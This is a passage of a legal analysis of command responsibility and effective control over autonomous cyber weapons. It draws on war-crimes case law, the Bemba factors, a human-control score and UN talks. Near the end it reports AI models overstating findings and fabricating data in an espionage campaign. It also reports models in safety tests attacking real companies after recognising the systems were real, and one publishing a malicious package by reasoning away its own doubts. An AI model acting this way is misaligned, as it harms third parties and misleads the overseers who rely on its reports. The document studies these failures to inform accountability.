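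The appeal judges' approach is closer to the legal definition, because a unit can be useful in battle to a commander who cannot prevent or punish its crimes. Combat orders are still relevant, since a unit that attacks when told to may also stop when told to. The detachment's disbandment suggests that it would obey even an unwelcome order, but it disbanded after the war had ended, months after the crimes.

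The majority had a good point about the army's failure to try to discipline the detachment, since a commander should not escape liability by assuming that discipline is impossible. But the prosecution has to prove that the commander could have acted, and because nobody tried, this is uncertain. The rest of the evidence on discipline was mixed at best. In 1994 a joint military and civilian force arrested two members of the detachment after the killing of a British aid worker, but they escaped from custody before the case was finished. Fadil Hasanagić, who commanded the 35th Division, testified that he had made another battalion commander comply by threatening to replace him, but lacked the authority to make the same threat to the detachment.

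Newton and Kuhlman (2010), in *Why Criminal Culpability Should Follow the Critical Path*, criticised the whole approach, arguing that courts still look for the kind of control found in traditional armies, so leaders of loosely organised forces can escape liability because of how their forces are structured. Under their alternative, commanders who field a force without proper means of making it obey the laws of war assume the risk of criminal liability for its crimes.

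This would remove a perverse incentive, since under the present test a leader may be safer from liability with undisciplined troops than with disciplined ones. But the appeal judges in Hadžihasanović's case rejected a similar argument, that commanders who choose to use an unruly force must accept the consequences. The argument may be a good reason to change the law, but Article 28 currently requires effective control, and choosing to take a risk with a force is not the same as having power over it.

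A cyber unit could resemble the detachment. Suppose the operator in version A belongs to a group of volunteer hackers who choose their own missions, use their own equipment and hide their names from the army. The commander might benefit from their attacks for months and still be unable to stop them from attacking a hospital, or to find out afterwards who did it. The operator's refusal would then be good evidence that the commander lacked control, whereas the same refusal by a soldier whom the commander could send to the military police the next morning would prove very little.

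### What the Bemba judgment says about disobedience

Buchan and Tsagourias write that the ICC trial judges in Bemba gave a subordinate's disregard of orders as an example of a situation where effective control is lacking. This overstates the judgment, because the judges treated such disregard only as possible evidence against control. Buchan and Tsagourias summarise the passage more accurately earlier in their article.

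A weapon that carries out an order wrongly has not refused it, so its error is different from a soldier's disobedience. But a soldier can disobey and still be under effective control, which means that showing a weapon did not disobey is not enough to show that its commander controlled it. In both cases the prosecution must prove what the commander could have done to prevent or repress the crime.

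Buchan and Tsagourias also cite the Hadžihasanović appeal to support their claim that commanders lack effective control over rogue weapons like the one in version D. The passage they cite is mostly about the detachment's combat operations within the army's framework, which the appeal judges found insufficient to prove control. It supports a different point, that a subordinate may stay within a commander's general plan without being under the commander's effective control. The abductions, which the judges discuss in detail later, are a better parallel for a rogue weapon, because the detachment was acting for its own purposes and against the army's instructions.

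### Refusing an unlawful order

A court also has to look at what the subordinate refused to do. Some refusals prevent crimes, and Article 33 of the Rome Statute gives soldiers a strong reason to make them. It concerns people who commit crimes because a government or a superior ordered them to. The order relieves them of responsibility only if they meet all of these conditions:

- they had a legal obligation to obey;
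- they did not know that the order was unlawful;
- the order was not manifestly unlawful.

An order is manifestly unlawful when its illegality would be obvious to an ordinary soldier, as with an order to shoot prisoners. Under Article 33, orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful. A soldier who carries out an order cannot use it as a defence if it is manifestly unlawful or if the soldier knows it is unlawful, but the article does not expressly create a right to refuse.

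A subordinate's refusal to commit a crime is weak evidence against a commander's effective control. Soldiers who refuse to shoot prisoners but follow every lawful order may be the most disciplined troops in the army. If their commander ordered them to protect the prisoners, they would probably do it. A commander may therefore be able to prevent crimes even if the troops would refuse an order to commit one.

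The order in version A is lawful on its face, and an operator who refuses it because he dislikes the commander is disobeying a lawful order. But suppose he has discovered that the brigade's servers also run a hospital's ventilators, and he knows that shutting them down would be a war crime. Article 33 would not protect him if he obeyed. His refusal would be evidence that he understood the law, but a court could infer almost nothing from it about whether the commander could have stopped him from committing a crime.

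## How control over an autonomous cyber weapon is assessed

A commander can't threaten software with arrest or send someone to bring it back, as he could with a soldier. Buchan and Tsagourias accept this but think it affects only the means of control. Commanders control soldiers through personal, physical and institutional means, and cyber weapons through technical ones, such as the weapon's code and network links. On this view, a court would apply the usual material-ability test, but would look for that ability in the weapon's design and connections.

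### The Bemba factors applied to a weapon

Buchan and Tsagourias think that most of the ten factors from the Bemba trial judgment apply to autonomous cyber weapons. As examples, they say that a commander can give a weapon orders, modify its operations, monitor it, replace it and withdraw it, but they do not work through the whole list. Some factors fit much better than others.

| Factor | Does it fit a weapon? | What it would mean |
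|---|---|---|
| (i) Official position and actual tasks | Yes | Who ran the operation, and what that person did |
| (ii) Power to issue orders | Yes | Setting the task before launch, and changing it later if a link exists |
| (iii) Capacity to ensure compliance | With translation | Testing, monitoring and override, with logs as evidence of what the weapon did |
| (iv) Capacity to move units or change the command structure | With translation | Handing the weapon's access keys to another unit |
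| (v) Power to promote, replace, remove, discipline and investigate | With translation | Reprogramming or withdrawal in place of discipline, and analysis of logs in place of an inquiry; promotion has no equivalent |
| (vi) Authority to send forces in and withdraw them | Yes | Launching and recalling the weapon, including every copy |
| (vii) Control over the means to wage war | With translation | Control of the servers, passwords and software flaws that the weapon depends on |
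| (viii) Control over finances | No | A weapon needs no pay, though a budget may show who runs the programme |
| (ix) Representing the forces in negotiations | No | A weapon has no interests to represent |
| (x) Representing the movement's ideology | No | A weapon has no beliefs |

Losing the last three factors matters little, since courts use them mainly for rebel groups without a regular chain of command. Translating discipline into reprogramming matters more, because a commander's disciplinary power can restrain a soldier even when the two are out of contact. A soldier on patrol with a broken radio still knows that he may face a court-martial when he gets back. Reprogramming, however, restrains a weapon only if someone can reach its code before the next strike.

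Buchan and Tsagourias also treat the power to replace a weapon as evidence of control. They borrow the idea from cases about leaders who commit crimes through an organisation, where a leader's ability to replace members is a sign of power over all of them. This makes sense before launch, but having a better weapon on the commander's server does not stop a faulty one that is already inside a hospital's network.

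The factors that count against control also have equivalents for autonomous cyber weapons. If the enemy captured a weapon and locked its owners out, a different authority would have exclusive control of it. A failed communication link resembles a malfunctioning chain of command. Buchan and Tsagourias add the presence of intermediaries who prevent the commander from exercising control, and apply this factor to programmers. Non-compliance remains hard to apply to a weapon that misapplies an order.

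### Control before, during and after an attack

**Before launch**, the commander can have engineers restrict the weapon to certain targets, on certain networks, for a certain time. The engineers can also give the weapon a list of protected targets, secure it against tampering and test it. Buchan and Tsagourias do not expect a commander to check for every possible defect, which they consider nearly impossible given how much code is involved.

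Some of these limits depend on the weapon's own classifications. A list of protected targets helps only if the weapon recognises them, and in version B it misclassified the hospital's servers as the brigade's. A time limit is more robust, because a weapon that must shut down after six hours will do so however it has classified the servers, as long as the timer works.

The choice of environment can also do much to keep a weapon from hitting civilians. Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, compared the anti-personnel landmine with the Phalanx, a gun that automatically shoots down missiles aimed at warships. Neither can tell a soldier from a civilian. States have widely condemned the landmine but accepted the Phalanx, because a fast, low-flying object heading for a warship is almost certainly a missile. Cyber commanders can seldom rely on the environment in this way, since military and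 civilian systems often share networks.

Control at this stage is weaker if the target network differs from the test network, or if the weapon keeps learning and no longer behaves like the version the engineers tested. A commander may also have no say in the design because another agency built the weapon.

**During the operation**, the commander needs to know what the weapon is doing and be able to change it. Buchan and Tsagourias conclude that a commander has effective control in the most favourable case they describe, where a constant link lets the commander watch the weapon in real time, correct its instructions, abort the attack or deactivate the weapon. The commander needs both monitoring and an override to prevent a crime, because an override is of little use unless the commander knows, for example, that a hospital is under attack.

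Speed can defeat both, since a weapon may find a server and disable it before anyone sees a report. But a court should look at each strike separately, as the Rwanda tribunal did with the incidents in Nizeyimana's case. If the weapon shuts down a hospital's systems one ward at a time over 20 minutes, the commander may have been unable to save the first ward but able to save the rest.

A weapon can also send back more data than anyone can read. The commander then has access to the facts but cannot make use of them, and an override that no human could use in time should count for little in the assessment. The remedy is mostly in the design, since engineers can make the weapon pause before attacking certain kinds of target or report only what a person needs for a decision. A commander who could have asked for these features and did not may be at fault, but that is separate from whether the commander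 could stop the weapon during the operation.

Closed networks remove monitoring and override together, as at Natanz.

**Afterwards**, the commander can investigate, have programmers patch the fault, and keep the weapon out of use until it is safe. Buchan and Tsagourias regard these steps as ways to repress a crime, relying on the Bemba trial judges' broad definition of "repress", which includes restraining and holding back. The word fits imperfectly because patching a weapon mainly prevents the next crime, rather than responding to the one already committed, as punishing a soldier does. It fits better if the harm is still going on. For example, if the weapon has encrypted the hospital's files, a commander who holds the key could help to end the harm by handing it over.

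These powers disappear if the weapon erases itself and its logs, or if only an outside company has the source code. Self-copying weapons are also harder to control, because removing one copy leaves the others running.

### A weapon that nobody can reach

Suppose the brigade's logistics servers are on a closed network that the brigade shares with a military hospital. An agent plants the weapon there with a USB stick, after which nobody on the commander's side can contact it. The weapon misidentifies the hospital's servers as the brigade's and shuts them down, and patients die. The commander could have cancelled the operation or narrowed the weapon's limits before launch, but can no longer do either.

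Courts require the superior to have control over the subordinate when the crime occurs or is about to occur. None of the main rulings on this dealt with a subordinate that was under full control until it permanently lost contact, so it remains open whether earlier control counts.

One answer is that control before launch does not count, because effective control is an ability and this commander no longer had it. The appeal judges in Hadžihasanović's case refused to infer control from the army's choice to use an unruly force, and launching a weapon that nobody can recall is a similar choice. That choice may be reckless, but recklessness at launch is a different wrong from failing to control a subordinate, and the Rome Statute's default rule on mens rea does not cover recklessness.

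The other answer is that control before launch counts, because the commander made all the important decisions while fully in control and nobody made any afterwards. Buchan and Tsagourias give this some support: they distinguish the general system of command, which includes training and preparation, from intervention in particular cases, and argue that courts should consider the two together. Haataja's idea of autonomy as control in advance also supports it, since the commander's limits still restrict the weapon after contact ends. If those limits were careless, the crime resulted from a failure to exercise control properly.

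Buchan and Tsagourias do not go this far. They write that a commander's control over a weapon in a closed network is open to question and must be proved case by case. They also insist that the duty to control the weapon continues after launch, even if the programming was sound. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a commander needs no control beyond good preparation.

The time between launch and strike should matter. If the weapon strikes 40 seconds after launch, a court could reasonably say that the crime was already "about to" happen while the commander still had a choice. That phrase no longer fits if the weapon first searches the network for three weeks. The weapon's built-in limits do not solve this, because they come from an ability the commander used to have. They can still restrain the weapon after contact is lost, but the commander can no longer repair them if they fail.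 For a weapon that runs for long out of contact, the first answer is closer to the existing case law.

A commander can usually punish soldiers who were out of radio contact when they return from patrol, but an autonomous cyber weapon may never return. If it doesn't, its commander can report the incident and correct other copies, but has no control over the copy that did the harm.

Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that the commander could still warn the enemy that the weapon is on its network and may commit a crime. The hospital's engineers could then disconnect the servers, which could save the patients. But a warning is weak evidence of control, because anyone who knew about the weapon could give one. Carrying a corrected copy into the network is better evidence, because it acts on the weapon itself. If that route is slow, a court following the Bemba appeal majority would expect less of the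 commander.

A cyber weapon may remain active after its commander has left the post. Buchan and Tsagourias discuss the logic bomb, code that stays hidden in a system until a set condition triggers it. They argue that a new commander who becomes aware of one planted under a predecessor must take all necessary and reasonable steps to prevent its activation. They present this as a case of successor responsibility, which the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected in 2003, but the tribunal was dealing with crimes committed before the change of command. If one officer plants a logic bomb in March, hands over command in April, and the bomb disables a hospital in May, the crime occurs under the new commander. Ordinary command responsibility should therefore cover the new commander, if he or she can still access the code. If nobody can, neither officer has control in May, and only the control exercised in March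 could support a conviction.

### Programmers

Programmers write the weapon's code and may update it during an operation. A commander who does not understand the code depends on them, which could suggest that the programmers have control rather than the commander.

Buchan and Tsagourias think programmers inside the chain of command seldom have effective control over the weapon. They keep it working, help the commander follow what it is doing and adjust it on request. They may greatly influence how it behaves, but this does not amount to effective control because they do not decide when to launch it, which targets have priority or when to withdraw it. They normally strengthen the commander's control, because the commander can order them to fix a fault.

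A programmer outside the chain of command can be a commander in very exceptional circumstances. Suppose a contractor makes the final programming decisions and fixes in advance how the weapon will respond to each situation, while an officer decides when and where to use it and never questions the programming. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that both have effective control, since control need not be exclusive and does not depend on formal rank. Both could be liable if the prosecution proved the other elements of Article 28. Buchan and Tsagourias do not extend this to manufacturers, developers, junior programmers or the officials who authorise a weapon for military use, because in their view these people have no command relationship with the weapon and no link to the particular crime.

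This argument depends on whether control exercised only in advance counts, which is unsettled. A contractor who fixes the weapon's responses beforehand and then has no further access to it has only this kind of control. If it does not count for the officer who launched the weapon, it should not count for the contractor either. Buchan and Tsagourias have a stronger argument when the contractor can still change the code while the weapon is running.

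### Procurement officials

Corn, who wrote about autonomous weapons in general, places the decisive stage of control even further from the battlefield, in the weapon's development, which is the equivalent of a soldier's basic training. A commander influences how soldiers use their judgement by training them, setting the tone of the unit and punishing misconduct. Corn argues that the commander has almost no such influence over an autonomous weapon and must largely trust that it can obey the law.

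Corn proposes three steps before armed forces field an autonomous weapon. The armed forces should define its task and purpose precisely, so that reviewers know what to test it for. The state should set national standards of legal compliance that every weapon has to meet. Lawyers who understand the technology should carry out the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires for any new weapon. Corn wants more confidence in a weapon than in a soldier, partly because engineers can examine software for faults more thoroughly than anyone can examine a person.

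Corn would also move criminal liability to this stage. Under what he calls "procurement responsibility", the official who approved a weapon would be criminally liable for violations it caused if the review was objectively inadequate and the failure was foreseeable. This would give officials a strong reason to be careful. Corn concedes that present doctrine cannot support such liability, because procurement officials rarely command anyone. Buchan and Tsagourias, applying existing law, exclude these officials for much the same reason.

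Others agree with Corn that procurement is important but do not adopt his view of liability. A March 2026 briefing by SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, was announced on the website of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The notice described procurement as the phase when states specify how humans and machines will interact. The contract may determine, for example, whether a weapon has an override.

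His account fits some cyber weapons better than others. A general-purpose tool that a cyber command buys and uses for years resembles the weapons he had in mind, unlike Stuxnet, which its makers designed for one plant and kept revising. When the same organisation builds, launches and updates a weapon, the person in charge of the operation may also have considerable control over its design.

### A numerical score for human control

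*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, October 2026) proposes quantifying these differences by scoring weapons from 0 to 1 on five dimensions and combining the scores into a weighted average.

| Dimension | What earns a high score | Weight | Stuxnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | The state has studied the weapon's behaviour in all the conditions it may meet | 0.25 | 0.60 |
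| Predict | The state can list the possible targets in advance | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Override | A designated operator can abort at any time | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Time | Hours pass between an action becoming visible and becoming irreversible | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Audit | Someone outside the unit can review a log of every action | 0.10 | 0.30 |

In symbols, with each letter standing for the score on one dimension:

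Human control = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

Stuxnet's score is 0.150 + 0.138 + 0.087 + 0.035 + 0.030 = 0.44. The ten other real operations that Nayak and colleagues scored range from 0.19 to 0.66.

They compare these scores with a threshold:

Threshold = 0.7π + 0.3(1 − 1/R)

Here π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian, and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm. With R at 15 and π at 0.85, the threshold is 0.875, and it rises to 0.98 for a purely civilian target. The 0.98 figure is legally odd, because attacking a purely civilian target is unlawful however well humans control the weapon.

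Nayak and colleagues warn that the weights, threshold settings and scores are illustrative, not fitted to data, and that no court has adopted an R of 15. As a check, they had a language model score the same cases in three runs. The model scored every real operation lower than they had, at 0.37 or less. It scored their one hypothetical well-governed system at 0.80 to 0.82, which is below the threshold, while their own score of 0.91 passed.

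Some of the scoring is questionable. Under their rules, a weapon with no way to abort gets zero for Override. They write that NotPetya, a destructive worm that spread worldwide in 2017, had no built-in abort, yet they gave it 0.29, the same as Stuxnet. Where public reports lacked the information, they used the lower score, which favours their finding that real operations fall short, although they describe it as a bias against that finding.

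Nayak and colleagues designed the score for questions of State responsibility, and it would be a poor guide to effective control under Article 28. A weapon that nobody can abort could still score 0.70 if it did perfectly on everything else, while one with a perfect override and zeros elsewhere would score only 0.30, although its commander might well be able to prevent a crime. The separate scores, especially those for Override and Time, would be more useful to a court than the total.

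### US and UN texts on human control

The main US policy is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, but both the 2012 version and the January 2023 revision exclude autonomous cyberspace capabilities. For the weapons it covers, the directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Corn cites the 2012 version as an example of setting standards before a weapon reaches the field, including a design that lets humans intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable.

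At the United Nations, a group of government experts has discussed lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, listed measures that match the stages of control fairly closely. It said states should limit a weapon's targets, duration, area and number of attacks, and ensure that it cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention. They should also ensure that someone can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can deactivate or destroy itself. The "and/or" would allow a weapon that nobody can deactivate in time, provided it can deactivate or destroy itself.

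By July 2026 the draft also required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called on states to keep these requirements. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, but according to Human Rights Watch the text no longer mentioned any of the four, or the design and development of weapons. Human Rights Watch blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the draft.

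The report still requires some predictability. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the group's chair said people must still be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The loss of traceability and explainability matters more for control after an attack, because a commander who cannot find out why a weapon hit a hospital will struggle to correct it. Not every state read the text as requiring an override at all times. Türkiye stated, in a United Nations transcript of the session before adoption, that references to control do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

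None of this is binding. In November 2026 the treaty's members gave the experts two more years. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. According to A News, the experts may recommend the accord's legal form, including a binding protocol.

It is unclear whether the UN text covers cyber weapons. The December 2025 draft does not mention them, but its definition is broad enough to include some, since it covers combinations of weapons and "technological components" that select and engage targets, even if they only damage objects. The chair also told delegates before adoption that what matters is what a system can do, whatever its purpose.

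However, the group works under a treaty on conventional weapons. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report, describes the agreed definition as covering weapons that engage a target with force, which doesn't easily fit software that deletes a database. The definition best fits a weapon like Stuxnet, which physically destroys machinery. The weapon in version B, which shuts down servers without breaking them, is a more doubtful case, even if patients die as a result.

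## When a weapon misapplies an order

In version B, a commander sends an autonomous cyber weapon to disable an enemy brigade's logistics servers, and it shuts down a hospital's servers instead. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that this differs from disobedience because the weapon is still carrying out the order. How much a court can infer from that about the commander's control depends on where the error occurred between the order and the attack.

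### How an order becomes an attack

A human operator who hears "disable the brigade's logistics servers" already knows what a brigade is and that a hospital isn't part of one. A weapon needs that knowledge in a form software can use. In simplified form, the process has five steps:

1. Programmers turn the order into an objective, such as disabling as many of the brigade's logistics servers as possible before 6 a.m.
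2. They write a target description, or train the software to build one from examples. It consists of features the weapon can observe, such as supply-management software, certain machine names and traffic to known army addresses.
3. The weapon gathers data by scanning the network and recording these features for each host, meaning each computer on it.
4. It classifies the hosts. Each gets a score for how well it fits the description, and the weapon flags every host above a set threshold as the brigade's.
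5. It attacks the flagged hosts and, if it has a link to its operators, reports what it has done.

The objective may leave out something the commander took for granted. If it measures only how many servers are disabled and sets no boundary, nothing will stop the weapon from going beyond the brigade's network.

The target description can mislead because its features are stand-ins for what the commander cares about. A hospital also tracks supplies, and it may use the same commercial software as the brigade. The Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* imagines a lieutenant in Yemen who orders an autonomous weapon to strike enemy sniper nests. The weapon fires on a civilian house because houses with similar features had often hidden snipers in an earlier conflict in the Caucasus. The lieutenant had previously given the same order to other units of that model without incident.

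Data can be wrong by accident or because the enemy has tampered with it. If the hospital took over the brigade's old network addresses last month, an out-of-date map will lead the weapon to the hospital's machines. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) cite researchers who warn that an autonomous weapon's behaviour may change substantially if someone poisons its data, or if conditions differ even slightly from those in training.

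A weapon that misclassifies its target is also likely to send the commander a false report. If it misclassifies the hospital's servers as the brigade's, it will report that it has disabled the brigade's servers, and a commander who reads that report has no reason to use the override.

### The same weapon on two networks

A weapon can also misapply an order on a large scale even if its classifier works as well as it did in testing. Suppose the classifier flags 95 per cent of military hosts and 2 per cent of civilian ones. Engineers test it on a range with equal numbers of each, and a commander then uses the weapon on a live network where only one host in a hundred is military. About two-thirds of the hosts it flags on the live network will be civilian, compared with about 2 per cent on the range.

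| | Test range | Live network |
|---|---|---|
| Military hosts | 500 | 100 |
| Civilian hosts | 500 | 9,900 |
| Military hosts flagged (95%) | 475 | 95 |
| Civilian hosts flagged (2%) | 10 | 198 |
| All flagged hosts | 485 | 293 |
| Civilian share of flagged hosts | 2.1% | 67.6% |

About one flagged host in 50 is civilian on the test range, compared with two in three on the live network, although the order, the code and both error rates are the same. The difference arises because the live network has so many civilian hosts that the 2 per cent wrongly flagged outnumber all the military ones.

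The general formula is:

Civilian share of flagged hosts = f(1 − m) ÷ [f(1 − m) + dm]

Here m is the military share of all hosts (the base rate), d is the share of military hosts that the classifier detects, and f is the share of civilian hosts that it wrongly flags as military.

Improving the classifier enough to solve this would be hard. To match the test range's 2.1 per cent on the live network, it could wrongly flag only two of the 9,900 civilian hosts, or about one in 5,000 instead of one in 50. Engineers could raise the threshold for flagging a host, but the weapon would then probably miss more of the brigade's servers.

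Limiting where the weapon goes is easier. If the commander confines it to a part of the network with 100 military and 100 civilian hosts, it should flag 95 military hosts and only two civilian ones. To do this, the commander needs to know roughly what is on the network, but doesn't need to understand the code.

These figures are optimistic because they assume the test results carry over to the live network. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo's reply to an article by the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, points out that an accuracy rate comes from a sample of data and may not predict how a system will perform in new circumstances. If the civilian hosts on the live network look more like military ones than those on the test range did, the classifier will wrongly flag more than 2 per cent of them.

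### Documented errors

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, because its flight path met the criteria for one. A British board of inquiry found that these criteria were too broad, because they covered missiles from around the world instead of the threat Iraq posed.

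The board also thought that the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to trust the system. They fired in what they believed was self-defence. A human approved the shot, but that decision was based on a mistake the computer had already made.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the AI company detected that September. A Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's model, Claude, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Human operators chose the targets and approved the major steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to exploitation.

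Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. It reported login credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results carefully. In one sequence Anthropic describes, the model worked for one to four hours, and a human then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. Such approval gives little control if the report is wrong and nobody has time to check it.

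The most relevant cases from 2026 happened during safety tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside contractor. Anthropic also set no limits on where the models could look.

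In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target and attacked the real company instead, obtaining credentials and access to a database. In all four, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but this never led it to stop.

In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. The package ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. Early on, the model wrote in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026, which was the actual year.

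In the third, an experimental model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later found evidence that the company had nothing to do with the exercise and stopped by itself.

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models had false information about where they were. On that account, the incidents are close to version B, since the models were carrying out their assigned task on the wrong machines. The company changed its assessment in September. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, an article on an Italian website, reported that the new assessment contradicted the July explanation and found biased reasoning by the model. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reported that the company was most concerned about reckless behaviour by Mythos 5.

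The September assessment added an incident from January 2026 involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search its records, and the search missed a set of test transcripts. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the company then extended the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The model had internet access by design in that test, so a mistake about internet access cannot explain every such incident.

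None of these systems was an autonomous cyber weapon in an armed conflict, but they show that the failures happen and that several can occur together. The capture-the-flag exercises, for example, combined an objective without limits, false information and conditions nobody had planned for.

### Buchan and Tsagourias's argument

Buchan and Tsagourias deal with misapplied orders in a single paragraph. Their argument has three parts:

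- Disobedience means that a subordinate refuses or disregards an order.
- A weapon that acts differently than instructed has done neither. It has executed the order differently because it processed the information differently.
- The order is therefore still executed "within the parameters of command and control".

They concede that the commander's effective control over the weapon's processing may be in question when crimes occur. They maintain that this would require different reasoning from a case of disobedience, but do not give that reasoning.

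The argument shows that version B is not disobedience. But "within the parameters of command and control" could mean that the weapon was still working on the commander's task, which is true in version B, or that the commander could still stop it, which does not follow. The El Mujahedin detachment fought within the Bosnian army's plans in 1993, and the appeal judges still found that its commander lacked effective control.

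The concession therefore matters more than its place in the article suggests. The weapon's processing made the hospital a target. If the commander could neither correct that processing nor halt the resulting attack, it does not help the prosecution that the weapon was acting on a lawful order.

Buchan and Tsagourias could reply that the processing is part of the commander's system. People on the commander's side wrote the target description, chose the training data and set the threshold, and they can change all three, whereas nobody can reprogram a defiant soldier. This is a good reason to look for control in the weapon's programming as well as in the override. But the prosecution still has to prove that this commander could have had the changes made in time to protect the hospital.

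### Why the reason for the error might matter

Effective control, as defined, does not seem to depend on whether the weapon refused an order or misapplied it. If a working override would have stopped the attack, the commander had the material ability to prevent the crime, whatever caused the weapon to target the hospital. A commander who had no means of stopping the attack or repressing the crime lacked effective control, even if the weapon was following the order.

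The distinction can still be useful as evidence, because the reason for a failure helps a court work out which measures would have succeeded. An operator who has just refused a lawful order may also refuse an order to stop, whereas a weapon that has misclassified a server will normally execute a stop command that reaches it. In that respect, a misapplied order is weaker evidence against control than a refusal.

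But it depends on the command. A weapon can obey "shut down now" without recognising anything, but to obey "spare all hospitals" it must recognise hospitals, so that order has the same weakness as a list of protected targets. If the weapon misclassifies hospitals, the commander would have to give an order that doesn't rely on its classification, such as one excluding a block of network addresses.

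A disobedient operator may be easier to control than a weapon that misapplies an order. He knows which servers belong to the hospital, so the threat of arrest may be enough to make him leave them alone.

A court would therefore need to know which step failed. If the objective lacks a boundary, a commander who can still communicate with the weapon can add one. If the classifier is faulty, the only quick remedy may be to shut the weapon down or give it a list of forbidden addresses. The commander will not know to take any of these measures if false reports hide the problem.

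### The soldier who honestly misunderstands

Version B is more like a human operator who makes an honest mistake than one who refuses an order. Suppose an operator tries to obey the commander's order but, after studying the network, mistakes the hospital's servers for the brigade's and shuts them down.

In a similar example from Heller (2023), a soldier attacks a Red Cross ambulance because he mistakes it for an enemy tank. Few people would conclude that his commander had lost control of him. If the commander had noticed the mistake in time, a radio message would probably have prevented the attack. The comparison supports Buchan and Tsagourias on control, because a subordinate's misunderstanding of an order is weak evidence of whether the commander could have stopped him.

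However, a commander can ask a soldier to repeat an order back, and a soldier who is unsure can ask what it means. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that programmers can build in something similar, so that a weapon refrains from acting when in doubt. This would help with hosts that score close to the threshold, but not with a hospital server that mistakenly gets a high score as a military target, because a high score would not count as doubt.

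Correcting the mistake may also take longer with software than with a soldier. A commander can tell a soldier that the vehicle with the red cross is an ambulance, and the soldier will understand at once. Engineers may need days to find out which features caused a classifier's error, retrain it and test it again. But they can run the same case through the software repeatedly until they find the fault, while a soldier may not remember why he mistook the ambulance for a tank.

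As Heller explains, the soldier who attacks the ambulance has not committed a war crime, because an honest mistake negates intent and knowledge even when it is grossly negligent. His commander therefore cannot be liable under command responsibility, which requires an underlying crime. Given this parallel, Buchan and Tsagourias need a separate argument that a weapon's error can be such a crime.

Mythos 5's conduct does not fit neatly as an honest misunderstanding, because the system identified that publishing the package might be a real attack and then reasoned its way to the opposite conclusion. A soldier would be doing something similar if he noticed the red cross on a vehicle but persuaded himself that it was a trick because he wanted to complete his mission. This is still not a refusal to obey. But better information may not correct a system that explains away the evidence it already has,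 so its commander would need a way to stop it that does not depend on its reasoning.

### Heller and his critics on human and machine error

An exchange in the *Harvard National Security Journal* also centres on the comparison between soldiers and weapons. Heller argued that critics of autonomous weapons had paid too little attention to how often soldiers make mistakes. He cited an estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. He accepted that machines would also make errors for which nobody was criminally responsible, but argued that this would count against them only if they made such errors more often than soldiers.

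Heller added that somebody may be responsible even when the person who launched the weapon is not. In his example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know about this weakness, but the programmer who tested it did. Heller thinks the programmer could be guilty of aiding and abetting a war crime.

Schwarz and Renic replied that Heller was comparing real soldiers with an idealised machine. They expect autonomous weapons to be brittle, because developers often build and test them on small, artificial or unsuitable datasets. They regard error as "a feature, not a bug" of probabilistic systems. They also traced two of his accuracy figures, both close to 95 per cent, to company publicity. One came from a promotional video for a device that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels.

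Bo questioned whether the comparison is possible. Reliable statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, and there is no agreed limit on how many errors an autonomous weapon may make. She also argued that human and machine errors are often linked. People choose and label the data a system learns from, and the system's output then influences other people's decisions. She cited a report that Israeli personnel using Lavender, an AI system that nominates targets, spent about 20 seconds on each one before authorising a strike.

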